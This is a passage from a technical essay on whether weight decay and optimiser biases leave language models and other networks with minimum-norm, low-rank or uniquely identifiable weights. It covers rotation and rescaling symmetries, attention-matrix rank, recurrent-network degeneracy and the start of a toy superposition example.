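- for Adam, v averages over at least as long a period as m, every weight has a non-zero gradient at the start, and the formula omits the stability constant, a small number that programmers add to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

The limiting direction then satisfies the KKT conditions of the maximum-margin problem, with another norm in place of the L2 norm. For Adam, that norm is the largest absolute weight, and for Muon it is the largest singular value in any layer. In practice, Muon often trains only the matrices and Adam trains the remaining weights u. The norm is then

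max{(η_A/η_M) × largest singular value, largest |uⱼ|}

where η_A and η_M are the base step sizes of the two optimisers. Changing their ratio therefore changes which solution counts as small.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theorem on two-layer networks that sorted 2,048 MNIST digits into odd and even. Gradient descent, Adam-like methods and Muon each reached the largest margin in their own norm, and the same was true with ordinary ReLUs. But the result for Adam depends on leaving out its stability constant. In an earlier analysis that kept the constant, Adam was biased towards the L2 margin, because the constant eventually outweighs the vanishing gradients.

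For AdamW, Gronich and Vardi cite a result of Xie and Li (2024) that does not require the loss to reach zero. On smooth problems, the points that AdamW can approach satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. Each step adds at most about η to a weight's size, and decay removes ηλ times that size, so the weight cannot settle above a bound of 1/λ, which is 10 at the usual λ = 0.1. In a matrix 4,096 wide that roughly preserves the length of its input, a typical weight is about 1/64, so the bound hardly constrains typical weights.

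Adam also undermines the argument that low-rank gradients lead to low-rank weights, because it rescales the gradient entry by entry, which can greatly raise its rank. For example, the matrix with entries i − j + ½ has rank two, but the matrix of its signs has full rank. Even with plain stochastic gradient descent, the bound of Galanti and colleagues would be far too loose. Each batch in the GPT-2 run held 65,536 tokens, so with λ = 0.1 and an error of 30%, the bound on the rank is about two billion, while the matrices are at most a few thousand wide.

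### When the norm does not affect the function

Language models repeatedly normalise their activations. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by the square root of their mean square, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). If a normalisation comes directly after a weight matrix W, multiplying W by any c > 0 leaves the function unchanged. The minimum-norm problem then has no solution, because we can always shrink W further.

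Since L(cW) = L(W), the gradient is at right angles to W. By Pythagoras, each gradient step then makes W longer unless decay shortens it. Only the direction of W affects the function, and a step of given length turns a long W less than a short one. Adam's steps have a nearly fixed length, so the turn is proportional to η/‖W‖, which researchers call the effective learning rate. (For plain gradient descent it is η/‖W‖², because the gradient also shrinks as W grows.)

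Suppose each update has length η‖u‖. The growth and the shrinkage cancel when

‖W‖² = η‖u‖²/(2λ)

and W then turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, which is 0.011 for η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1. Quadrupling λ halves the norm and doubles the effective learning rate. The norm at which W settles thus depends on the training settings and does not measure how simple the function is. The formula also fits the steady-state analysis in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), in which the weight norm shrinks steadily as the step size falls. Reducing the decay in proportion to the step size keeps the norm roughly constant.

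Transformers have this symmetry only in part. Each block adds its output to its input, so doubling the block's last matrix makes the block's contribution larger relative to everything else. We therefore need experiments to find out whether weight decay acts through the effective learning rate in a real language model.

### Decay as a learning-rate schedule

D'Angelo and colleagues first studied the effect of weight decay in GPT-2, where decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. Reduced overfitting could not explain the improvement, because training and held-out losses were nearly equal even without decay. They then trained a model without decay, adjusting its step size to reproduce the effective learning rate of the decayed runs, and its whole loss curve matched theirs.

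This also explains why decay helps only late in training. Without it, the weights grow and the effective learning rate falls early. Decay keeps the rate higher, which speeds up learning but adds noise to the weights, so the loss can be worse at first. When the step size falls towards the end, the noise fades and the progress remains. The adjusted step size failed to replace decay only in bfloat16, a number format with few digits used to save memory, where the matched run without decay diverged.

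Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the idea more strictly. They made the weight norms follow very different paths and adjusted the step sizes to keep the effective learning rate the same. In 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to a billion weights and with AdamW, Muon and a sign-based optimiser, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average. By comparison, changing only the random seed in their reference model shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. They also repeated D'Angelo and colleagues' experiment with λ = 0.1 and found an average difference of 0.0048.

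In another run, Liu and colleagues let the norm grow faster than under weight decay in the last phase of training, and the final loss was lower, which is strong evidence that the benefit does not come from small weights themselves. Exact scale symmetry does not explain the match either. When they removed the normalisation of queries and keys in the attention heads, and then froze the learned gains of the remaining normalisations, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.018, even though freezing the gains should have made the symmetry more exact.

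Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss. Two runs with the same loss curve may have different weights, so decay could still influence the encoding.

### Stronger decay when data repeat

The results differ when text is scarce and the model sees it many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding passes or weights eventually raised the held-out loss. When they tuned weight decay, step size and number of passes together, the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion.

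Other work also finds that strong weight decay helps when training data is repeated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula in which a single coefficient measures the harm from repetition, and a decay of 1.0 lowered that coefficient by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best decay rises with repetition, up to 1.6 for a model of 30 million weights. When the text is mostly fresh, the best decay falls as the amount of training data grows. For the billion-weight OLMo-2 model, Han and colleagues found the lowest held-out loss at a decay of 0.6 with 20 tokens per weight, but at 0.1 with 140.

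Weight decay reduces overfitting when data repeat, but the small norm may not be the reason. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes with the same decay and different initial step sizes. After they lowered the step size, the runs reached the same norm and training loss but different test errors. They attribute the benefit of decay to the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which decay and large steps together sustain. It is unclear whether this explanation applies to language models trained on repeated data. The question may soon matter more, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining computation quadruples.

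### Trained matrices are not low rank

Yunis observed that rank falls during training in smaller networks, but a falling rank can still be high, as it is in larger language models. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of BERT, Pythia with 410 million weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives their distribution for a large matrix of independent random numbers. For an n × n random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, the singular values range from 0 to 2σ√n.

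Training added singular values above this range, most clearly in the query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. The corresponding directions often lined up with those in which the layer's input varies most, so they probably carry learned features. The attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the random distribution, which is hard to reconcile with a process that starts near zero and adds only the necessary directions. *SMoA* (2026), which builds on these measurements, describes pretrained transformer matrices as numerically near full rank, with a long tail of singular values and no sharp drop.

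The small values could still be leftover noise. To test this, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time. Deleting the largest values hurt predictions the most, but in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth hurt them more than deleting groups from the middle. A small singular value can matter if training lowered it so that the layer ignores a direction that a random matrix would pass on.

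Fine-tuning can also make small singular values important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the smallest singular values after fine-tuning, but stayed about the same when they deleted them before. Yunis deleted the smaller half of the singular values in smaller networks with little loss of performance, so how much the small values matter evidently depends on the model and its training history. Reading only the largest singular directions of a fine-tuned model may miss the changes that fine-tuning made.

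### Paired attention matrices

The strongest theoretical case for low rank in transformers concerns attention. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores through the product W_KᵀW_Q, and the value and output matrices also act through their product. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) analyse a loss that depends on two matrices A and B only through ABᵀ, with the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). They prove that every local minimum of the penalised loss is also a local minimum of the original loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, among the matrices whose rank the two factors allow.

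Weight decay on two factors A and B begins to act as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product before training converges. Under gradient flow, decay shrinks the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB in proportion to e^(−2λt), and when the imbalance is zero the two penalties are equal. In a two-layer linear network trained on half the squared error with suitably scaled inputs, each singular value s of the target becomes s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.4, the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. Decay on a single matrix would divide them all by 1.4, leaving the rank at five.

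In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the squared-norm penalty on each pair of attention matrices nearly equals the nuclear norm of their product. This shows that weight decay penalises the nuclear norm in a real model, but not that the penalty is strong enough to lower the rank much. They also trained language models with 125 million weights, in which a decay of 0.1 noticeably lowered the rank, measured as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Raising the decay on the attention matrices from 0.1 to 0.25 slightly worsened predictions, while the same increase on the feed-forward matrices improved them.

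Han and colleagues repeated the measurement in billion-weight OLMo-2 models and found a much smaller effect at the default weight decay of 0.1, where the query–key and value–output products were both nearly full rank. Full rank here means the maximum that the size of an attention head allows, which is already far below the width of the model. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but barely changed that of the value–output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product held steady up to a decay of 1.0, beyond which both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

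The theorem also does not cover models that normalise their queries and keys before comparing them, as some recent models do. In these models the scores do not depend only on W_KᵀW_Q, so the equivalence with the nuclear norm does not follow.

Stronger weight decay also made some information easier to extract from the models' internal activations. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations to recognise the sentiment or topic of a text. Accuracy was generally higher, at every layer, in models trained with more decay. This does not show how the models compute the sentiment or topic.

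### How much of the first step remains

At the scale of these experiments, weight decay has two well-established effects. It controls the effective learning rate, and it acts much like a nuclear-norm penalty on paired matrices, which lowers the rank of query–key products when the decay is well above the default. Neither effect brings ordinary pretraining to minimum-norm weights.

The biases of Adam and Muon towards particular norms plausibly persist to some extent in language models, but the theorems do not cover such models, and these biases would not obviously make the weights easier to read. A bound on the largest weight favours spreading a computation over many weights, and a bound on the largest singular value can favour full rank. Models trained on repeated data with ten to thirty times the usual weight decay plausibly come closer to low rank. Measuring their singular values would test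 this directly.

The evidence does not support the claim that pretraining reaches a maximum L2 margin, makes weight matrices low rank throughout, or sets most individual weights to zero. So for language models trained in the ordinary way, the first step of the argument fails in the form that the other two steps depend on.

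## What a small norm leaves undetermined

Ordinary pretraining does not bring language models to minimum-norm weights, but training may come closer with smaller networks and stronger weight decay. The second step of the argument is that the smallest weights that compute a function form a single encoding, or a few that hardly differ. This is nearly true for the product ab = 6, where minimizing the norm leaves only the sign of the factors undetermined, but with matrices much more is left undetermined.

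A function-preserving transformation changes the weights without changing any output. Weight decay can favor one of two settings related by such a transformation only if their norms differ. To test the second step, we therefore need to know which of these transformations also leave the norm unchanged.

### Rotating a linear hidden layer

Let a two-layer linear network with two hidden neurons compute the matrix M = diag(4, 1), which has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The network multiplies its first input by 4 and copies its second. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is twice the nuclear norm of M, which is 2(4 + 1) = 10. Setting both layers to diag(2, 1) reaches this minimum and gives each input its own hidden neuron.

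The layers W₁ = R diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(2, 1) Rᵀ have the same product W₂W₁ for every rotation R, because RᵀR is the identity. Rotation also preserves the length of each column of W₁ and each row of W₂, so the sum of squared weights is always 10.

| Encoding | First layer, row by row | Second layer, row by row | Sum of squares | L1 norms of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 10 | 3 and 3 |
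| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1.41, −0.71), (1.41, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) | 10 | 4.24 and 4.24 |
| Rescaled | (20, 0), (0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0), (0, 10) | 500.05 | 20.1 and 10.2 |

The rescaled encoding is as easy to read as the aligned one, since both have one neuron for each input, but weight decay rules it out. Weight decay does not rule out the rotated encoding, in which both neurons respond to both inputs.

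An L1 penalty would separate the two. Rotating by an angle t multiplies each layer's L1 norm by |cos t| + |sin t|, which is 1 at multiples of 90 degrees and larger everywhere else. With two hidden neurons, the smallest total L1 norm is 6, and only the aligned encoding reaches it, up to the order and signs of the neurons. The penalty favors the aligned encoding because M is diagonal in the coordinates of its inputs and outputs. Ordinary training does not include such a penalty.

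### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues generalise this picture to any training set. They arrange the inputs as the columns of X and the targets as the columns of Y. Two layers fit the data as well as a linear network can when

W₂W₁XXᵀ = YXᵀ

Among these solutions they distinguish four nested or overlapping classes, according to what else the weights minimise.

| Class | Also minimises | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
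|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares solution, the smallest single matrix that fits the data. Every general solution then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

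W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

Q is any matrix with independent columns, and the superscript ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions it does not map to zero. The terms with Q perform the task. Pᵢ selects the input directions that occur in the data but do not affect the targets, and Pᵤ selects the directions that never occur. The matrices Γ₁, Γ₂ and Γ₃ are arbitrary, apart from a condition on the rank of Γ₁, so the first layer can pass on almost any information about irrelevant inputs. The correction Ψ in the second layer cancels the effect of those inputs on the output. H = W₁X holds the hidden activations, and Γ₃ acts only on hidden directions that no training input reaches.

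Minimising the weight norm removes every one of these extra terms and leaves

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where the columns of R have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The hidden activations of two inputs x and x′ then have the inner product xᵀVSVᵀx′, in which R no longer appears. All lengths and angles in the hidden layer are therefore fixed. If we plot the activations as points, the shape of the cloud depends only on the data, and its orientation is free. For diag(4, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) always produce activations of lengths 2 and 1 at right angles. In the rescaled encoding, the lengths are 20 and 0.1.

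Minimising the representation norm also fixes the similarities, but to different values than minimising the weight norm does. Suppose the training inputs for diag(4, 1) are (10, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest weights still use diag(2, 1), which gives hidden lengths of 20 and 1. Minimising the representation norm instead scales the first input by about 0.63, which gives lengths of 6.3 and 1. The two classes of solution coincide only when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

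Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with 16 items, such as a pea, that the network must place in a hierarchy of categories. Each item's input is a random vector. Under the smallest representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden activations. Under the smallest weight norm, the activations also reflected chance similarities between the input vectors. In both cases the individual neurons looked unstructured because of the free rotation. A researcher would learn something about the task here by comparing distances between activations, but not by inspecting neurons one by one.

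### Robustness to noise

Besides weight decay, a requirement that the network work when its inputs or weights are noisy could narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues calculate what that requirement would select.

Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each input coordinate raises the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖². This increase depends only on the product W₂W₁, so robustness to input noise selects the least-squares solutions and leaves the hidden layer almost arbitrary.

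Noise in the weights has a different effect. If every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected sum of squared errors rises by

σ²(n‖W₁X‖² + ‖X‖²‖W₂‖²)

plus a constant, where n is the number of outputs. When the noise in each layer is scaled to make the two coefficients equal, the minimisers are exactly the solutions with minimum representation norm. For diag(4, 1) with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 0.002 to the squared error of the aligned and rotated encodings and about 0.1 to that of the rescaled one. Robustness to weight noise therefore has the same blind spot as weight decay. It excludes lopsided encodings but cannot tell one rotation from another.

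### What a ReLU changes

Rotating a linear hidden layer doesn't change the network's function if the next matrix undoes the rotation, because nothing is applied in between. With a ReLU in between, most rotations do change the function. For example, a ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

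A transformation Q of the hidden neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever the other weights are, only if applying Q before the ReLU has the same effect as applying it afterwards. Suppose one neuron has a negative input and the others have input zero. The ReLU outputs zero, so Q must map that input to a vector with no positive entries, which means that Q's columns have no negative entries. Now suppose neuron i has input 1, neuron j has input −s with s > 0, and the others have input zero. The result must be column i of Q however large s is, so column j must be zero wherever column i is positive. Each row of Q therefore has a single positive entry, and Q can only reorder the neurons and multiply them by positive numbers.

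Minimum norm fixes the relative scale of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, because it requires the two to have equal length. The neurons can still be reordered without changing the norm. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, but they differ only in how we number the neurons, so they do not matter to someone reading the weights.

This supports the second step, but rotations are again possible where a ReLU network computes something linear. Two neurons with incoming weights w and −w and outgoing weights v and −v together compute v(w·x). By using each row of W₁ and its negative, a network with four hidden ReLU neurons and no biases can compute diag(4, 1) from the rotated encoding as well as from the aligned one. The sum of squared weights is 20 at every angle, which is the smallest possible. Because f(x) = ½(f(x) − f(−x)), the matrices vⱼwⱼᵀ must add up to 2M, which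 has a nuclear norm of 10, and the sum of squares is at least twice that norm.

The data can remove this freedom again. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, two neurons are enough and the least sum is 10. The paired neurons above would now add unnecessary norm, so at the minimum every neuron must be active on all inputs, and its incoming weights cannot be negative. The two columns of W₁ must also be at right angles. Two columns without negative entries are at right angles only if no row has a positive entry in both, so each hidden neuron responds to only one input. For this function, the same penalty gives mixed or unmixed neurons depending on whether negative inputs occur.

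### Copies, cancellations and idle neurons

Even when rotations are not free, a neuron can split. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, and replace it with k copies, each with incoming weights w/√k and outgoing weight v/√k. Since a ReLU passes positive factors through, the copies compute

k × (v/√k) × ReLU(w·x/√k) = v ReLU(w·x)

and their sum of squares is k(‖w‖² + v²)/k, the same as before. The copies need not be equal. Any factors c₁, …, cₖ whose squares sum to 1 will do, so a network with spare neurons has a continuous range of minimum-norm encodings. (The L1 norm rises by a factor of √k for equal copies, so an L1 penalty would merge them.)

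These copies are easy to recognise because their incoming weights point in the same direction. If each copy has several outgoing weights, those must also be proportional from copy to copy. For example, a neuron with incoming weights of length √5 and outgoing weights proportional to (3, 4), also of length √5, has a sum of squares of 10. If two neurons that detect the same thing replace it, one for each output, the smallest possible sum of squares rises to 2(3 + 4) = 14. Weight decay therefore favours one shared detector over a separate detector for each output.

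Other ways of adding structure that doesn't affect the function also increase the norm. The table starts from one neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights both have length a.

| Change to the network | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| None, or reorder the neurons | 2a² |
| Split into k copies, dividing all weights by √k | 2a² |
| Duplicate, halving only the outgoing weights | 2.5a² |
| Add a neuron with incoming length a and no outgoing weights | 3a² |
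| Add two neurons of the original size whose outputs cancel | 6a² |
| Multiply incoming weights by 10 and divide outgoing by 10 | 100.01a² |

An exact minimum therefore has no cancelling pairs, no idle neurons, and no incoming weights along directions absent from every training input, like the leftover (4, −3) in linear regression.

Braun and colleagues tested several such changes on two-layer networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained on MNIST digits from eight random starts. They rescaled neurons, added idle ones, duplicated neurons and halved their outgoing weights, or added incoming weights along unused input directions. All four changes raise the norm if the original weights are balanced, but noise affected the changed networks differently. Noise in the weights harmed the rescaled, idle-neuron and duplicated versions more than the original, although duplication partly averaged the noise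 away. The weights added along unused input directions mattered only when the inputs were noisy.

In another MNIST experiment, the researchers adjusted the weights of a trained network until its hidden activations on 1,024 images, displayed as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. Its exact outputs could change, so the experiment shows how much networks can differ while giving the same classifications, which is more than they can differ while computing the same function. But changes that preserved the function exactly were also enough to make the similarities between hidden activations uninformative about the digits.

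### When the function determines the weights

The weights of a ReLU network are identifiable if all other weights that compute the same function in the same architecture differ from them only by reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. For identifiable weights, the second step holds almost automatically, because once the function is fixed, weight decay determines only the scales.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that such weights exist in every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide. These weights form an open set, so small changes do not destroy the property. The set of functions such a network can compute therefore has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, minus one for the scale of each hidden neuron. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one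 output has 25 parameters, including biases, and six hidden neurons, so its set of functions has 19 dimensions.

An open set need not contain most weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which further freedom can arise:

- a neuron never becomes active, so small changes to its weights have no effect;
- two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them can vary;
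- a later ReLU flattens distinctions that earlier layers made;
- the activations of a layer lie in a flat subspace, and a neuron in the next layer can change its weights outside it.

To estimate how common this is, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and measured how many independent ways the function could change under small changes to the weights. With as many inputs as neurons per layer, 25% of depth-4 networks reached the maximum at width 5 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the figures were 1% and 5%. These networks were untrained, so the results do not measure how much freedom training leaves.

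Weight decay should remove some of the freedom in a network's weights by shrinking those that do not affect the function, but it does not make the remaining weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks in which no neuron is superfluous, yet a continuous range of weights still computes the same function.

Minimum norm can also reduce identifiability. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) shows that a network with "twin" neurons is not identifiable, and split copies are the simplest example of twins. In the maximum-margin limit, any two neurons that respond to the same margin examples point in the same direction, as split copies do. The theorems about typical weights may therefore exclude the kind of weights that a bias towards small norm would produce.

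Most of these theorems also assume that we know the function on every input, but training fixes it only on a finite dataset. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which finitely many inputs are enough to rule out nearby alternative parameters, apart from rescalings.

A unique encoding can still be hard to read. If a tangled network is identifiable, no untangled network of the same architecture computes the same function, so weight decay could untangle it only by changing the function, for example on inputs outside the training set.

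### Freedoms inside a transformer

A transformer combines layers in which individual neurons matter with stretches of purely linear computation, where the rotations of the diag(4, 1) example reappear.

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_KᵀW_Q, so multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A and W_K by the inverse transpose of A leaves the scores unchanged. The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. If a head works in 128 dimensions, A has 128² = 16,384 free entries. Requiring the smallest norm reduces the choice to rotations and reflections, but rotations in 128 dimensions still have 8,128 independent angles.

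Some architectures remove part of this freedom. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through angles that depend on it. The free rotation of queries and keys can then only turn each pair within its own plane, which leaves one angle per pair, or 64 in a head of 128 dimensions. The freedom between values and outputs remains, because the position rotations act only on queries and keys.

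We can still read a head despite this, because both products are easy to compute. The freedom in the residual stream, the vector to which every block adds its output, is harder to avoid. If the model uses RMSNorm without learned gains, rotating the whole stream does not change its length, so RMSNorm commutes with the rotation. We can then rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it to compensate, which leaves the model's outputs and the L2 norm of every matrix unchanged. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the rotation has about 8.4 million independent angles.

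The L2 norm itself gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to represent one thing, although learned gains do make some coordinates special and Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. Inside the feed-forward blocks, the neurons are a meaningful set of coordinates, because rotating their activations would generally change the function the network computes.

### Recovering the coordinates

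A free change of basis stops being an obstacle once someone finds a good basis. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to find one automatically for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next. They trained the networks on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and searched for the smallest architecture that solved each task perfectly. Even after this search, the weights typically looked random.

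Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights. When the update of the hidden state is linear, apart from constants,

h ← Wh + Vx + b

we can replace h with Ah for any invertible A. The network then uses AWA⁻¹, AV and Ab in place of W, V and b, and the matrix that reads h absorbs A⁻¹. Training has no reason to prefer the A that a person would choose.

Their method therefore chooses A after training. It first rescales the hidden state to vary equally in every direction, which makes the later steps numerically stable. It then brings W as close to diagonal form as possible, simplifies the input weights, removes redundant constants and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. Many weights were nearly integers in the new basis, and in some tasks all of them were.

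One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. The program extracted from it without the change of basis had five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483, and each update mixed several of them. With the change of basis, the program extracted from the same network had five variables that held the last five inputs, and its output was their sum.

The full method, which also converts hidden states to integers or bits and searches for formulas, produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed when the hidden states were too noisy to match to integers, or when the network stored information in continuous quantities, as in the task of finding the most frequent number.

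The hidden states also bear on the second step, because the integers usually lay along directions that were not at right angles, so the encodings were skewed as well as rotated. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are many more skewed encodings than simple ones, and a linear readout works equally well with both. A small L1 penalty on the weights sometimes aligned the integers with the axes, as we would expect from the diag(4, 1) example.

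### Small weights or small activity

Recurrent networks also provide a case in which minimum norm comes close to fixing the encoding completely. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network that receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its state x decays unless the recurrent weights W sustain it:

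dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t), with the output c·x

Here u(t) is the pulse, b holds the input weights, and the output weights c have length 1. For the smallest ‖W‖² + ‖b‖², the optimal recurrent matrix is W = αccᵀ, which has rank one. All of the memory then sits in the single direction c, where it decays at the rate 1 − α. The input must start larger by a factor e^((1−α)τ) to compensate, so the total cost is

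α² + e^(2(1−α)τ)

For a delay of 3, the cost is e⁶ (about 403) without recurrent weights and approaches 2 as α approaches 1. Under some further assumptions, gradient descent from small weights finds a similar rank-one solution.

The direction c is still arbitrary. If it points along one neuron, W has a single entry close to 1. If it spreads evenly over 100 neurons, all 10,000 entries of W are close to 0.01. The norm, rank and mechanism are the same in both cases. The network holds a single value steady until it uses it.

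Minimising total activity instead of weights gives a very different mechanism. Holding a value steady takes a lot of activity, so the best networks pass a weak signal along a chain of directions and amplify it just in time for the output. The recurrent matrix then has high rank. The directions in which activity varies most are not those that most influence the output, so someone who looked only at the largest activity would miss the parts of the chain that matter.

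*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) offers a similar lesson for nonlinear networks. Its method trains a series of networks on one task and penalises each one for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. The later networks stopped holding information at fixed points and kept it in patterns that changed over time, encoding the task's variables more nonlinearly. Some of them did better on difficult new conditions. Good performance alone therefore does not narrow the choice of solution, but ordinary training clearly does, since it did not find these solutions.

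### How far apart trained networks end up

The theory describes which encodings are possible. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues examined which ones training reaches. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks with Adam and no weight decay on four tasks, including remembering binary values and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts to a similar loss and measured how much the networks differed.

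They compared recurrent weight matrices by the L2 norm of their difference, after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts how its activity changes from step to step, then measured the difference between these rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. They also compared errors on sequences or delays twice as long as in training.

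| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Features that change more during training | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty on nuclear norm or L1 norm | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The last row supports a version of the second step, because penalties that favour low rank or sparse weights brought independently trained networks closer together. But ordinary weight decay applies an L2 penalty to a recurrent matrix instead, and Huang and colleagues did not test one.

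The changes in dynamics are better evidence than the weight comparison that the penalties affected how the networks work. Both penalties shrink the weights, and halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them without making their encodings any more alike. These networks also use tanh, which is symmetric about zero, so flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all weights into and out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. A comparison that allows only for reordering neurons counts such a flip as a difference.

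In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026), harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. Huang and colleagues think this is because harder tasks allow fewer mechanisms but force the weights to travel further from their random starts. They advise researchers looking for a common mechanism to use larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks. Two networks trained on a harder task could therefore share a mechanism but have weights that need to be decoded separately.

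One way around this is to compare networks without first choosing coordinates. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two transformers use the same algorithm by measuring how well linear maps translate between their activations, with other implementations of each algorithm as a baseline. On a task with six hand-written algorithms and 100 networks for each, networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but 0.01 against the two counting algorithms.

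They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, consistent with earlier work that found a different circuit in each family.

Such comparisons call for caution because, in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the classes of solution the two came from, and less on whether they computed the same function. Sun and Toneva's baseline should reduce this problem because it includes several versions of each network, but those versions cover only a small part of the possible encodings.

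Even complete knowledge of the weights may not determine which algorithm the network implements. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits in a network, and one circuit can support several algorithmic descriptions.

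## Tangled encodings: superposition and fractured representations

Minimum norm often does not distinguish a tangled encoding from a plain one, because rotating a linear hidden layer leaves the norm unchanged. In other cases the biases favour one or the other, depending on which measure of size training tends to keep small and on the network's capacity. The best-studied example is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French.

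### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that squeezes n feature values into m hidden numbers and then has to reproduce them:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the hidden-layer direction that represents one feature. Suppose there are five features and two hidden dimensions, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A simple solution gives two features an axis each and ignores the other three. The best constant output for an ignored feature is its average, p, so the total expected squared error is 3p(1 − p).

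The alternative is to space all five directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. An active feature then leaks into the other outputs. Its two neighbours receive 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two farther features receive −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative leaks, and a negative bias can remove the positive ones. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447, a single active feature produces 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 at its own output and 0 at the others.

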